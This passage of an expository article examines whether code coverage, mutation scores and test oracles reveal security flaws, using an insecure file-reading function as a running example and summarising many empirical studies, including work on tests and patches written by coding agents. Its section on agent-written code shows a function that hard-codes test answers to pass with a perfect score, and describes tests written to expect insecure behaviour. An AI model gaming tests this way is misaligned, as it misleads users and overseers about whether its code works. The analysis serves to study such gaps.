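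*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) measured how often errors from real and artificial faults survive a program's later steps. In its example, a faulty line computes 3 × *x* instead of 2 + *x*, and a later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. If *x* is 5, the faulty line gives 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the error disappears. If *x* is 4, the remainders are 0 and 2, and a test can detect the error. Across 386 real bugs, the rate of such disappearances was negligible when the researchers tested individual methods. It was 11.4% when they ran a whole compiler, which supplied 132 of the bugs.

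Du and colleagues tracked more than 43,000 mutations, which are small automatic edits to code, in ten open-source projects. When a test executed a mutation, the mutation corrupted the program's state in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the project. Between 85% and 93% of those corruptions lasted to the end of the test, but many went unnoticed because no test checked the affected value. In one of their examples, a test charges a customer's account and checks the remaining balance. The mutation wrongly cancels the customer's membership, but the test still passes because it doesn't check the membership.

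These results suggest that tests miss more ordinary faults because of a weak oracle than because of failed propagation. Many security faults are also hard to trigger. A random edit usually corrupts the state as soon as it runs, but the missing containment check does no harm until someone supplies an unusual name.

### Does coverage predict how many faults a suite finds?

Coverage could still be a useful guide if suites with more of it tend to find more faults. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known test of this idea. Inozemtseva and Holmes randomly drew 31,000 smaller suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. For each program, they drew 1,000 suites of each fixed size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on). They measured each suite's statement, decision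 and modified condition coverage, and judged its effectiveness by the share of mutants, copies of the program with one small deliberate change, that made at least one test fail.

They then ranked the suites by coverage and by effectiveness, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, τ between coverage and the share of all mutants detected was 0.79 to 0.95. But larger suites naturally cover more code and detect more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell, generally to a low or moderate level. For the date library Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and type of coverage.

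Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured how thoroughly each suite checked the code it ran, by counting only the mutants in that code. For the database HSQLDB, this measure correlated negatively with coverage (−0.35), even before they held suite size constant. Its higher-coverage suites ran a lot of code without checking it well. Stricter coverage criteria did not help, because the three types of coverage ranked the suites almost identically. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not serve as a quality target.

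*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) reached a more favourable conclusion. A developer usually has a single suite and wants to know whether it needs more work, and rarely has to choose among a thousand random suites for one program. The study therefore compared one suite per project, starting with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub and using the more than 200 for which its tools produced results. For suites written by developers, statement coverage predicted the share of mutants detected with an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Branch coverage reached 0.92 and path coverage 0.75. Statement coverage was also the best predictor for automatically generated suites, but with an R² of only 0.72. Accounting for project size and code complexity did not significantly improve the predictions from statement coverage.

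The R² of 0.94 probably overstates the relationship somewhat, since the researchers forced their regression line through zero, which tends to raise R². Kendall's τ does not depend on that choice and was still 0.82. The use of mutants to measure fault detection is a bigger concern. Mutation tools spread their changes over nearly all lines of a program, and a test cannot detect a change in a line it never runs, so statement coverage and mutant detection are bound to be related. Groce and colleagues warn that the link between coverage and real faults may be much weaker, because nobody knows how real faults are distributed.

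The researchers looked at real faults in two versions of SpiderMonkey, the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. For each version, they used 192 randomly generated test suites, each produced by 30 minutes of testing. Branch coverage had a modest correlation with the number of faults found, 0.31 for one version and 0.36 for the other, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. However, the suites came from two different test generators, and when the researchers looked at each generator separately, the positive correlation disappeared in three of the four combinations of generator and version. Coverage indicated which generator found more faults, but mostly not which suites from the same generator did.

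This may help explain why the 2014 studies disagree. Gopinath and colleagues compared suites from different projects and developers, which differ in many ways, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared random subsets of the same suite, which differ mostly by chance.

### The argument over suite size

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that it was a mistake to hold suite size fixed. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or cover untested code, not to reach a set number, and the suite grows as a result. The number of tests is also partly arbitrary, since a developer can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check. Because size and coverage rise together, holding size fixed removes much of the variation in coverage, which weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection.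 A weak correlation at fixed size therefore does not show that coverage is useless.

They also object on statistical grounds to studies that ask whether a suite finds one particular real fault. The answer is either yes or no, so it cannot correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If the score is normally distributed, the highest possible correlation is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault, and 0.58 when 90% or 10% do. For one bug in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect the fault, so a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. Even a perfect measure of suite quality would then have a correlation of only 0.56, which looks mediocre. This second objection does not apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated coverage with a continuous mutation score.

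Chen and colleagues propose a fairer comparison. For each of 231 real faults, they built a suite by adding only tests that increased coverage, and compared it at every step with a random suite of the same size. The coverage-guided suites were more likely to detect the fault. Once they had covered everything, however, coverage could no longer guide the choice of tests, and adding tests that detected new mutants gave better results. When the researchers reduced a fault-detecting suite to just enough tests to preserve its coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault.

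They also introduced a measure called probabilistic coupling, which relates a known fault *f* to a test goal *g*, such as "execute this line":

coupling = P(a test detects *f* | the test satisfies *g*)

If every test that satisfies the goal also detects the fault, the coupling is 1. A fault's score is its highest coupling with any goal, so irrelevant goals do not lower it. The four original tests of the insecure `read_user_file` give a score of zero because none detects the flaw. Adding the fifth test, which requests `../other/key`, raises the score to 1/3. Three tests run the line that returns the file's text, one of them detects the flaw, and no other line or branch has a higher coupling. A tester who picks one of those three tests at random to cover the line will miss the flaw two times out of three. Coupling measures how reliably tests that satisfy a coverage goal detect a known fault,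 but it cannot be calculated for an unknown vulnerability.

### Coverage when a language model writes the tests

Coding agents often write tests as well as code, and developers commonly judge those tests by coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the earlier research using about 101,000 tests written by 11 language models. The tests targeted 318 Java methods with known bugs, and each model saw either the fixed or the buggy version of a method. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

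When the models were given fixed code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Among suites from a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models were given buggy code, coverage poorly predicted bug detection both within and across models. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a buggy method reports that two equal pieces of text are different, and a model given this code wrote a test that expected the wrong answer.

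An agent that writes an insecure function may repeat the mistake in its tests. For the insecure `read_user_file`, it might write a test that expects `../other/key` to return the other user's text. The suite would still have full coverage, but it would fail a corrected version of the function.

Tests written by language models also tend to miss the unusual cases that security checks depend on. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. The tests tried null inputs in only 35% of the cases where they were relevant, negative inputs in 24% and empty inputs in 39%. They were especially weak at checking error handlers, scoring 0.10 on a measure of whether tests detect changes to that part of the code. Some tests failed because their expected results were wrong, but these could still add to coverage.

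Some developers now use coverage to train models to write tests. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for this task, reports that recent work has rewarded total coverage, the extra coverage that each new test adds, or the extra mutants it kills. In the insecure version of `read_user_file`, one test with an empty name and one with an existing file cover all the code. After those two tests, a test for path traversal adds no coverage, so it would receive no reward under a scheme that rewards extra coverage.

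*SpecForge* (2026), a method by which coding agents improve themselves, also has a model generate tests until branch coverage passes a set threshold or stops improving. In each round, the model receives the source code and the lines its tests have not yet covered, and it works out the expected behaviour from the source code. For the insecure function, such a loop could stop after two tests. If the source code is wrong, the model may also copy its errors into the expected results, as in the example from Zhao and colleagues.

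### What low coverage establishes

Low coverage supports a firmer conclusion than high coverage does. If no test runs a piece of code, the probability of reaching a fault there is zero, and so is the probability of detecting it. The tests provide no evidence about how that code behaves.

Tests can leave much of the code unexamined even in mature software. *CFIghter* (2025) presents a tool that adds control-flow integrity, which protects against attackers diverting a running program to code of their choice. The tool uses a project's own tests to find where this protection causes problems. In four widely used collections of command-line tools, those tests ran between 42% and 75% of the lines, so the paper treats the number of problems found as a lower bound.

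It is harder to say how often real vulnerabilities are in code that tests never run. *SoK* (2026), a study of web browsers' attack surface, compared 2,233 memory-corruption vulnerabilities reported from 2016 to 2025 with the line coverage that fuzzers achieve in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome. It flags categories in which the most bug-ridden group of components has less than 30% coverage. This can show where more fuzzing is needed, but a component's overall coverage does not show whether a fuzzer had already run the faulty lines without detecting the flaw. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the old tests on the versions that contained each flaw.

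In at least one famous case, a coverage report would have shown a problem. In 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in the code that its iOS devices used to verify secure connections. A programmer had accidentally repeated the line `goto fail`, and the second copy made the program skip the rest of the function, including the call that checked the server's signature. The function could then report success without checking the signature. Since no input could reach the skipped call, every coverage report would have listed it as unexecuted. Groce and colleagues doubt that this would have been enough, because a developer might have replied that the case was hard to test and that the signature check had its own tests.

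## What does a mutation score say about vulnerabilities?

Mutation testing checks whether a test would fail if a line of code were wrong, while coverage shows only whether the test runs that line. A tool makes many mutants of a program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the test suite on every one. If all the tests pass on a mutant, a real mistake of the same kind could probably go undetected too.

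### How the score works

Mutation operators are the rules for changing a program to create mutants. Common ones swap one comparison or arithmetic sign for another, negate a condition, change a constant or delete a statement. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant that no test kills is called live.

Some mutants are impossible to kill because they always behave like the original. In `read_user_file`, for example, a tool might change `name == ""` to `name <= ""`. Python puts the empty text before all other text, so no other name is less than or equal to it, and the two conditions always agree. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the score:

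mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

People have to identify equivalent mutants largely by hand. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) note in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that the general problem is undecidable, so no tool can recognise them all.

The insecure `read_user_file` has four obvious mutants, and the four original tests kill them all. Negating the condition makes the function reject `notes.txt`. Deleting the exception means that an empty name causes a different error from the one the test expects. Dropping the folder from the path makes the function look for `notes.txt` in the wrong place, and returning an empty text fails the test that expects "hello". The repaired version has the same four mutants and one more, which lacks the containment check:

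| Mutant | Insecure version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the empty-name condition | killed | killed |
| Delete the empty-name exception | killed | killed |
| Drop the folder from the path | killed | killed |
| Return an empty text | killed | killed |
| Delete the containment check | does not exist | live |
| Mutation score | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The insecure function gets the higher score, just as it had the higher coverage. Mutation tools change or delete existing code, and none of the common operators would add a containment check. The live mutant of the repaired version helps by showing a line that no test checks, but a developer gets this hint only after someone has written the line.

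A mutation score can therefore measure how well a test suite detects a missing security check only if the mutants are made from a secure version of the program. Benchmarks for coding agents often include a human fix for each task, which could serve as that version. If the fix contains the check, the benchmark's builders can delete the check and see whether any test fails. They can't learn anything about the check by mutating the fix if the human developer also forgot to include it.

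A mutation score can be inconclusive even when the original code is secure. The fifth test, which requests `../other/key`, kills the last mutant and raises the score to 100%, but the half-right check that looks only for double dots still passes every test.

### The two assumptions

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct. The coupling effect is that tests that uncover simple errors also tend to uncover much more complex ones.

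Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated both formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. For a program under test *P* and a set Φ of programs "close to" *P*, the competent programmer hypothesis is that *P* or some program in Φ is correct. If the hypothesis holds, *P* passes every test, and the tests distinguish *P* from every program in Φ that behaves differently, then *P* must be correct, for the same reason as in Budd and Angluin's argument about a stated set of alternatives. The hypothesis adds a reason to believe that the set contains a correct program.

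Φ is usually far too large to check, so testers use a small subset μ, the mutants with a single change. The coupling effect is the assumption that if a suite distinguishes *P* from everything in μ, it also distinguishes *P* from everything in Φ. The half-right check is a counterexample because the five tests kill all five mutants in the table but miss this more complicated fault.

Budd and colleagues proved that coupling always holds for some restricted kinds of program. One kind is the decision table, which lists rules such as "if condition 1 is true and condition 2 is false, take action A". A table with *n* conditions and *m* rules has at most 2*nm* mutants of the kind they used. Under their assumptions, tests that kill all of these mutants also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. For a table with ten conditions and five rules, 100 tests are enough to do this,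 compared with 1,024 to test every combination of conditions.

The proof requires every rule to lead to a different set of actions. Budd and colleagues found that, without this requirement, a set of tests can kill every mutant of one table yet fail to distinguish it from another that behaves differently. This matters for security because a rule about access typically either allows or refuses it, so any policy with three such rules breaks the requirement.

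An experiment called "beat the system" tested the method on 11 ordinary programs with 25 known errors. For each error, an expert in mutation testing who knew what the error was tried to find test data that killed every mutant without exposing it. The expert succeeded for only five errors. Branch coverage would have caught only eight of the 25. This was a hard trial for the method, because an ordinary tester doesn't try to avoid finding errors, but there were few programs and one person did most of the testing.

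The results for missing code were better than the file-reading example might suggest. The expert could hide only one of six errors in which the program omitted all the steps for some special case. Mutants can expose an omission indirectly, because killing one may require an unusual input that also triggers a fault elsewhere in the program. In a statistics routine that Budd and colleagues examined, one line used the wrong array element. Killing a mutant of a different line required an upper limit below one, which made the faulty line cause an out-of-bounds error. This doesn't happen with `read_user_file`, because ordinary file names and an empty name kill all the mutants of the insecure version. Budd and colleagues thought that missing paths and missing clauses in conditions were probably the hardest errors for any testing method to detect.

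### How well mutants represent real faults

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested the coupling effect on 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. The study generated 230,000 mutants from the fixed versions. For each bug, it compared pairs of developer-written suites that differed in one test, where one suite missed the bug and the other caught it. If the suite that caught the bug also killed more mutants, the study counted the bug as coupled to those mutants.

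By this measure, 73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant. Tests that caught a bug without increasing statement coverage killed only two additional mutants on average, and 40% of them killed none. Tests that caught a bug and increased coverage killed an average of 28 additional mutants.

For the other 95 bugs, or 27%, the test that caught the bug killed no additional mutants, so a developer who wanted a higher mutation score would have had no reason to write that test. Just and colleagues examined these bugs by hand and concluded that stronger versions of existing operators could represent 25 of them and new operators another seven. They found no suitable operator for the remaining 63, more than one in six of all the bugs. Most of those came from a wrong or oversimplified algorithm.

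Several of the uncoupled bugs resemble security faults. In one, a charting library inserted text into a web page without escaping characters that a browser might treat as code. This omission is a common cause of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people view. Just and colleagues proposed a new mutation operator that removes escaping calls. Other bugs arose when a developer read a value directly instead of using a helper function that checked it. Existing tests already killed all the mutants inside the helper, so a test that exposed the missing call killed no additional mutants. An agent could make the same mistake by not calling a project's well-tested function for checking paths.

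Papadakis and colleagues were more sceptical. They studied 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs in C programs. For each bug, they drew 10,000 random suites and correlated a suite's mutation score with whether it found the bug. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when they were the same size. As in the coverage studies, suite size accounted for much of the apparent relationship.

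Chen and colleagues object to holding suite size fixed and include this study in their criticism. Their point that a yes-or-no outcome limits the correlation also applies here. Mutants could still be useful despite the low correlations. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites were more likely to find the bug, by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. They found no significant improvement for 93 of the Java bugs and nine of the C bugs.

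They also found a likely reason for the weak correlations. Most bugs had at least one mutant that behaved much like them, but only about 1% of all mutants were even moderately similar to the bug under study. A mutation score counts every mutant equally, so the few that resemble a particular bug hardly affect it. For example, a suite can kill 99% of a large program's mutants and miss the one that deletes a security check.

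Google avoids this problem by not using the score. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's system, which shows developers individual surviving mutants during code review. It mutates only changed lines that the tests already run, makes at most one mutant per line, and shows no more than seven per file. Google generated almost 15 million mutants this way in about six years. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they changed, and the less likely later mutants in that file were to survive.

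To find out whether these mutants could have prevented real bugs, the researchers took 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed and generated nearly 400,000 mutants of the faulty and fixed code. They counted a bug as coupled if some mutant was live in the faulty version and the test that came with the fix killed the same mutant in the fixed version. By this definition, 1,043 bugs (69%) were coupled. The mutants of the faulty code were available before anyone knew of the bug, so the method doesn't always need a correct version to start from. The reviewer of a faulty change could have seen a live mutant and asked for a test that would also have exposed the bug.

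The other 459 bugs had no such mutant. Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of these and found no obvious mutation operator that could represent 23. If that sample is typical, mutation can't represent about 14% of all the bugs, which is close to the share that Just and colleagues found. Petrović and colleagues concluded that mutation testing helps to assess whether an algorithm is correctly implemented, but not whether it is the correct algorithm. The insecure `read_user_file` correctly implements the wrong algorithm. It joins a folder and a name and opens the result, which is unsafe when the name comes from an untrusted user.

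Both research groups also found that tools usually avoid deleting statements such as `return` and `break`, because the altered program may not compile or may run forever. Many security checks refuse a request by returning early, so a tool that skips these statements may never remove those checks.

### Mutants that imitate vulnerabilities

Most of the bugs in these studies were not necessarily security flaws, so several researchers have designed operators for security. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. In 2017 Loise and colleagues observed that the standard operators of PIT, a popular Java tool, were unlikely to produce security-related mutants. They wrote operators that imitate common security mistakes in Java, and used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to check that the mutants resembled the intended flaws.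 Other researchers have imitated memory errors in C, deleted rules from access control policies, or removed authorisation checks from models of web applications. An operator that removes authorisation checks from code would produce the mutant of `read_user_file` that survived. However, someone has to study each type of flaw and write an operator for it, and developers may dismiss the resulting mutants as unrealistic.

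Garg and colleagues tried a language model instead. Their tool, µBERT, hides one piece of a program, such as a variable name or a comparison sign, and uses the model CodeBERT to fill the gap. CodeBERT was trained on more than 6.4 million programs, so its five most likely suggestions tend to look like code a programmer might write. Each suggestion that compiles and differs from the original code becomes a mutant.

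The researchers applied µBERT to the fixed versions of 45 Java programs that had once contained a known vulnerability. Each program had at least one vulnerability-witnessing test, which fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. A mutant counted as mimicking the vulnerability if it failed exactly the same tests as the vulnerable version. One vulnerability was a path traversal in code that builds web addresses. The fix checked the new address for single or double dots, and one mutant checked the parameter's name instead, so the check no longer prevented the path traversal.

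Of 16,409 mutants, 646 (3.9%) mimicked a vulnerability, and these covered 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities. They were unevenly spread, with one flaw in the document library PDFBox accounting for 308. Without PDFBox, the share of mutants that mimicked a vulnerability falls to 2.4%. Six vulnerabilities had only one mimicking mutant each. µBERT produced 502 mutants for the three path traversal vulnerabilities in the collection. Five of these mimicked their vulnerability, and they covered two of the three. The third had 177 mutants, none of which mimicked it.

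The type of flaw may matter too. All four infinite loops had a counterpart, but only two of the six flaws catalogued under permissions, access control, authentication or privileges did. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, and µBERT made only about a dozen mutants for some programs.

Under a looser comparison, 40 of the 45 vulnerabilities had at least one mutant that failed one or more of the tests that exposed the flaw. But many of these mutants also fail other tests, so a developer could kill them with an ordinary test and never write the one that reveals the vulnerability. Mutants that fail exactly the tests that expose the flaw are more useful, because they stay live until someone writes such a test. Even this stricter match depends on the available tests. For most of the vulnerabilities, only one test exposed the flaw, and a mutant could fail that test and still behave differently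 from the vulnerable code on other inputs.

| Study | Real faults | What counted as a match | Faults without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | 357 Java bugs | The test that catches the bug also kills additional mutants of the fixed code | 27% |
| Petrović and colleagues | 1,502 bugs at Google | A mutant is live in the faulty code, and the fix's test kills it in the fixed code | 31% |
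| Garg and colleagues | 45 Java vulnerabilities | A mutant fails exactly the same tests as the vulnerable code | 44% |

The last figure used a stricter match and a different tool, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two and doesn't prove that vulnerabilities are harder to imitate than ordinary bugs. But it does mean that a suite could kill every mutant in such a collection and still have no test designed for a large share of the known flaws.

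Because so few mutants resemble vulnerabilities, Garg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which ones do. They trained it on 36 programs at a time and tested it on the other nine. Of the mutants it flagged, 80% were mimics, and it found 51% of all mimics. Its predictions could help a developer decide which live mutants to examine first. But the mutants still come from code in which someone has already fixed the vulnerability.

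### When an agent writes the code

Budd and colleagues stated the competent programmer hypothesis for a person with a good understanding of the task. They made an explicit exception for programs they called "pathological", which pass the tests without being close to anything correct. Here is a pathological version of `read_user_file`:

```python
def read_user_file(folder, name):
    if name == "notes.txt":
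        return "hello"
    if name == "work/plan.txt":
        return "draft"
    if name == "":
        raise ValueError("empty name")
    raise FileNotFoundError(name)
```

This function never opens a file. It passes the four original tests because it contains their answers. It also has a mutation score of 100%. We can make nine mutants by negating any of its three conditions, deleting any of its four `return` or `raise` statements, or replacing either returned text with an empty one, and at least one of the four tests kills each mutant. A human developer would be very unlikely to submit such a program, but it receives the maximum score under an all-or-nothing reward.

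An agent can write this particular program only if it knows the tests, and Mehta and colleagues, among others, keep the new tests hidden during training. Language models also learn from a lot of human code before reinforcement learning begins, so most of what they write probably resembles human code. That is some reason to think that agents often satisfy the hypothesis. The reward provides no such reason, because a nearly correct program and a pathological one receive the same reward if their test outcomes are the same.

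An agent can also be competent in the everyday sense and still violate the formal hypothesis. The insecure `read_user_file` is only a few lines away from the repaired one, and most programmers would call it nearly correct. But standard operators can't add the missing lines, so if Φ contains only programs those operators can reach, it contains no correct program.

The choice of operators also reflects the mistakes people make. Budd and colleagues added one after noticing that Fortran programmers often confused Fortran's `DO` loop with ALGOL's `FOR` loop. If agents make different mistakes, their code may need different operators. Researchers could find out by repeating Just and colleagues' experiment with insecure patches from agents. They would mutate a secure version of each patch and check whether the test that exposes the vulnerability kills any mutants that the rest of the suite does not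 kill.

When the agent also writes the tests, it can raise the mutation score with tests that expect insecure behaviour. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the changed one, so the score measures how thoroughly the tests check for the program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. For example, a test that wrongly expects the insecure function to return the other user's text for `../other/key` kills the mutant that returns an empty text, so it counts as a good test.

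Model-written tests may also be poor at killing the mutants that matter most for security. If the weakness Shi and colleagues found in tests of error handlers extends to code that rejects forbidden requests, a mutant without the containment check would usually survive.

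## How can a test tell that something forbidden happened?

A test can request `../other/key`, receive another user's file and still pass if nobody has specified that this text is forbidden. The oracle is the part of a test that distinguishes allowed output from forbidden output. For some programs, nobody can write one in the usual way, by specifying the expected output. Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable" in 1982. Barr and colleagues quote a description of them as programs written "in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, a physicist who writes a simulation to find an unknown result has no expected result to put in a test.

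In security testing, the tester often knows the rule, such as "never open a file outside the folder", but can't list the right output for every input.

Barr and colleagues define an oracle *D* as a function that accepts or rejects an observed behaviour *a*, and compare it with an ideal oracle *G* that is always right:

*D* is sound if *D* accepts *a* only when *G* does.

*D* is complete if *D* accepts *a* whenever *G* does.

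An unsound oracle accepts some violations, and an incomplete one rejects some acceptable behaviour. A crash detector is nearly complete, because acceptable runs rarely crash. But it is far from sound, because it accepts every insecure run that ends normally.

### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups: 317 on specified oracles, 245 on derived oracles, 76 on implicit oracles, and 56 on cases where no automated oracle exists and a person has to judge.

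| Oracle | Basis for its judgement | Security failures it can detect | Security failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of what the program must do | Violations of any rule that someone has written down | Violations of a rule that nobody wrote down |
| Derived | Documentation, earlier versions, other programs or other runs | A new version that drops a permission check | A flaw that the old version already had |
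| Implicit | General knowledge that some events are nearly always errors | Crashes, hangs and memory errors | A normal-looking reply that contains forbidden data |
| Human | A person's judgement | Anything the person recognises as wrong | Anything the person overlooks or never sees |

An assertion, a condition that the program checks as it runs, is a simple specified oracle. The containment check in the repaired `read_user_file` could serve as one. Specified oracles can in principle detect any kind of security failure, but most projects have no formal specification, and existing specifications may leave out the behaviour that matters.

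Regression tests are the most common derived oracle. They check that a new version still does what the old one did, so they treat any flaw in the old one as correct. Tools such as Daikon instead watch a program run and infer rules that always held. Daikon often infers false or irrelevant rules, and people are poor at filtering them. In one experiment that Barr and colleagues describe, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

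Testers can use implicit oracles on almost any program without knowing what it is for. Sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer make these oracles stronger. AddressSanitizer adds checks to a compiled program and stops it when it reads or writes memory it should not. Heartbleed allowed such a read, so a sanitizer could have exposed it if a test had sent a message with a false length. A missing permission check, like the flaw in `read_user_file`, doesn't misuse memory, so a sanitizer can't detect it.

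### How much a crash detector misses

Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, measured how many planted faults popular fuzzers can find. They used 31 mutation operators to make 141,278 mutants of seven C and C++ test targets. Some operators imitated common programming errors, and others imitated weaknesses from the CWE catalogue or recently reported vulnerabilities.

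Each fuzzer spent 48 hours on the original program, building a collection of inputs that ran as much code as possible. The researchers then tried those inputs on the mutants and gave the fuzzer another hour on the mutants that went undetected, which they tested in groups to save time. To confirm a detection, they reran the crashing input on both programs and counted it only if the original exited normally and the mutant exited differently.

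The best fuzzer, AFL++, ran the changed code in 30.9% of the mutants. It detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of all mutants:

| Outcome for AFL++ | Share of all mutants |
|---|---|
| Never ran the changed code | 69.1% |
| Ran it but detected nothing | 22.1% |
| Detected the mutant | 8.8% |

About three quarters of the missed mutants were therefore in code that the fuzzer never ran, so a better oracle alone would not have found them. To learn about the rest, the researchers examined 100 mutants that had also survived 24-hour runs. Eleven were equivalent to the original program and five might have caused a crash. The other 84 changed what the program did but were unlikely to crash it.

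If that small sample is typical, crash-only detection explains roughly 84% of the misses in code that AFL++ ran, or about a fifth of all its misses. Its share of all misses would probably rise if fuzzers reached more code, since many of the mutants in the newly reached code would not cause crashes either.

AddressSanitizer raised AFL++'s overall detection rate only slightly, from 8.8% to 9.1%. AFL++ detected a larger share of the mutants it reached, 34.2% instead of 28.3%, but it reached fewer of them, almost entirely because of one image encoder. Extra time hardly helped either, as 24-hour runs on 690 surviving mutants detected only three.

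### Tests that witness a vulnerability

For a known flaw, a developer can write an oracle for the exact forbidden behaviour. Vulnerability-witnessing tests, like those Garg and colleagues ran on their mutants, send an input that triggers the flaw and check the result.

*A Match Made in Heaven?* (Iannone, Bui and Scandariato, 2025) gives an example from Apache JSPWiki, a program for running wikis. In CVE-2019-0225, a path traversal flaw, the function `getForwardPage` returned the path in a visitor's request, and the program forwarded the request there. The fix makes the function always return `Wiki.jsp`, the wiki's own page.

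The witnessing test, `testNastyDoPost`, creates a request with the path `/wiki/Edit.jsp` and passes it to the program. It then checks that the program forwarded the request to `/Wiki.jsp?page=Main&`, the main wiki page. The vulnerable version forwards it elsewhere, so the test fails. The test can detect the vulnerability without a crash because the developers knew where the request should go.

The test turns a prohibition into one expected output, which makes it both too narrow and too strict. It exercises only one path, so it would pass a patch that blocked that path and no others. It would also fail a patch that refused the request with an error, even though that patch might be secure.

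Researchers have found few such tests. The main Java collection, Vul4J, contains 108 witnessing tests for 79 vulnerabilities in 51 projects. Its creators inspected 899 vulnerabilities and could reproduce only those 79, about 9%. Iannone and colleagues gathered 39,542 other test methods from the same projects, so the witnessing tests made up about 0.3% of the total.

The 9% is not the share of vulnerabilities that have a test, because many attempts failed when old projects would not compile or needed software that was no longer available. The creators also looked only at the tests that existed just after each fix, and developers sometimes add a witnessing test later. Iannone and colleagues labelled the other 39,542 tests, 99.7% of the total, "Unclear" because they lacked evidence on whether those tests relate to security. Some may check passwords or permissions without witnessing any of the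 79 vulnerabilities.

They also trained language models to find more examples by reading test code, without having to build old projects. In 427 other Java projects with 1,238 known vulnerabilities, the models found 224 confirmed security-related tests and correctly matched 35 tests to 29 vulnerabilities. These are minimum counts because the models miss some tests.

### Stopping the exploit and repairing the program

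A tester can also run a known exploit against the patched program and check whether the attack still works. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, compared this check with the tests developers wrote for their own fixes. They collected 112 historical security-relevant bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and asked coding agents to repair them.

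Each patch went through four checks. The patched program had to build, run the exploit ten times without the crash associated with the vulnerability, and pass the project's existing tests. It then had to pass tests the agent had not seen, which the original developers had added with their fix.

| Model | Stopped the exploit | Passed the developers' tests | Share of exploit-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests |
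|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The existing tests hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones, since 94.6% to 97.3% of patches passed them. For Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models, about one in three patches that stopped the exploit still failed the developers' tests.

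The share of those patches that left the program vulnerable may be less than a third, because a patch can block an attack and still fail the developers' test by breaking a legitimate use. In one case, PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints, crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])` because the program treated the number and the empty list as text. The developers corrected the condition that caused this mistake. A more defensive patch would leave that condition alone and raise an error if either endpoint was not text when the program was about to treat both as text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. However, the defensive patch also rejects calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP allows by design. The developers' test includes that call, so the defensive patch fails.

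The developers' tests check whether a patch behaves as the developers intended, in both security and ordinary behaviour. To find out how many failing patches were still exploitable, someone would have to attack each one in new ways.

An agent can also use the exploit to guide its patch. Le and colleagues had Sonnet 4.0 patch the 62 Go bugs with and without the exploit's source code. With the code, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

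### Stating a prohibition without listing outputs

Testers can avoid writing an expected output for every input by checking a rule that all outputs must satisfy. In a property-based test, the tester states the rule and a program generates the inputs. Most tools generate them at random, but this version for `read_user_file` tries every combination of a few parts, so its result is repeatable:

```python
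from itertools import product

PARTS = ["", ".", "..", "work", "data", "other", "key"]

def test_never_returns_outside_text():
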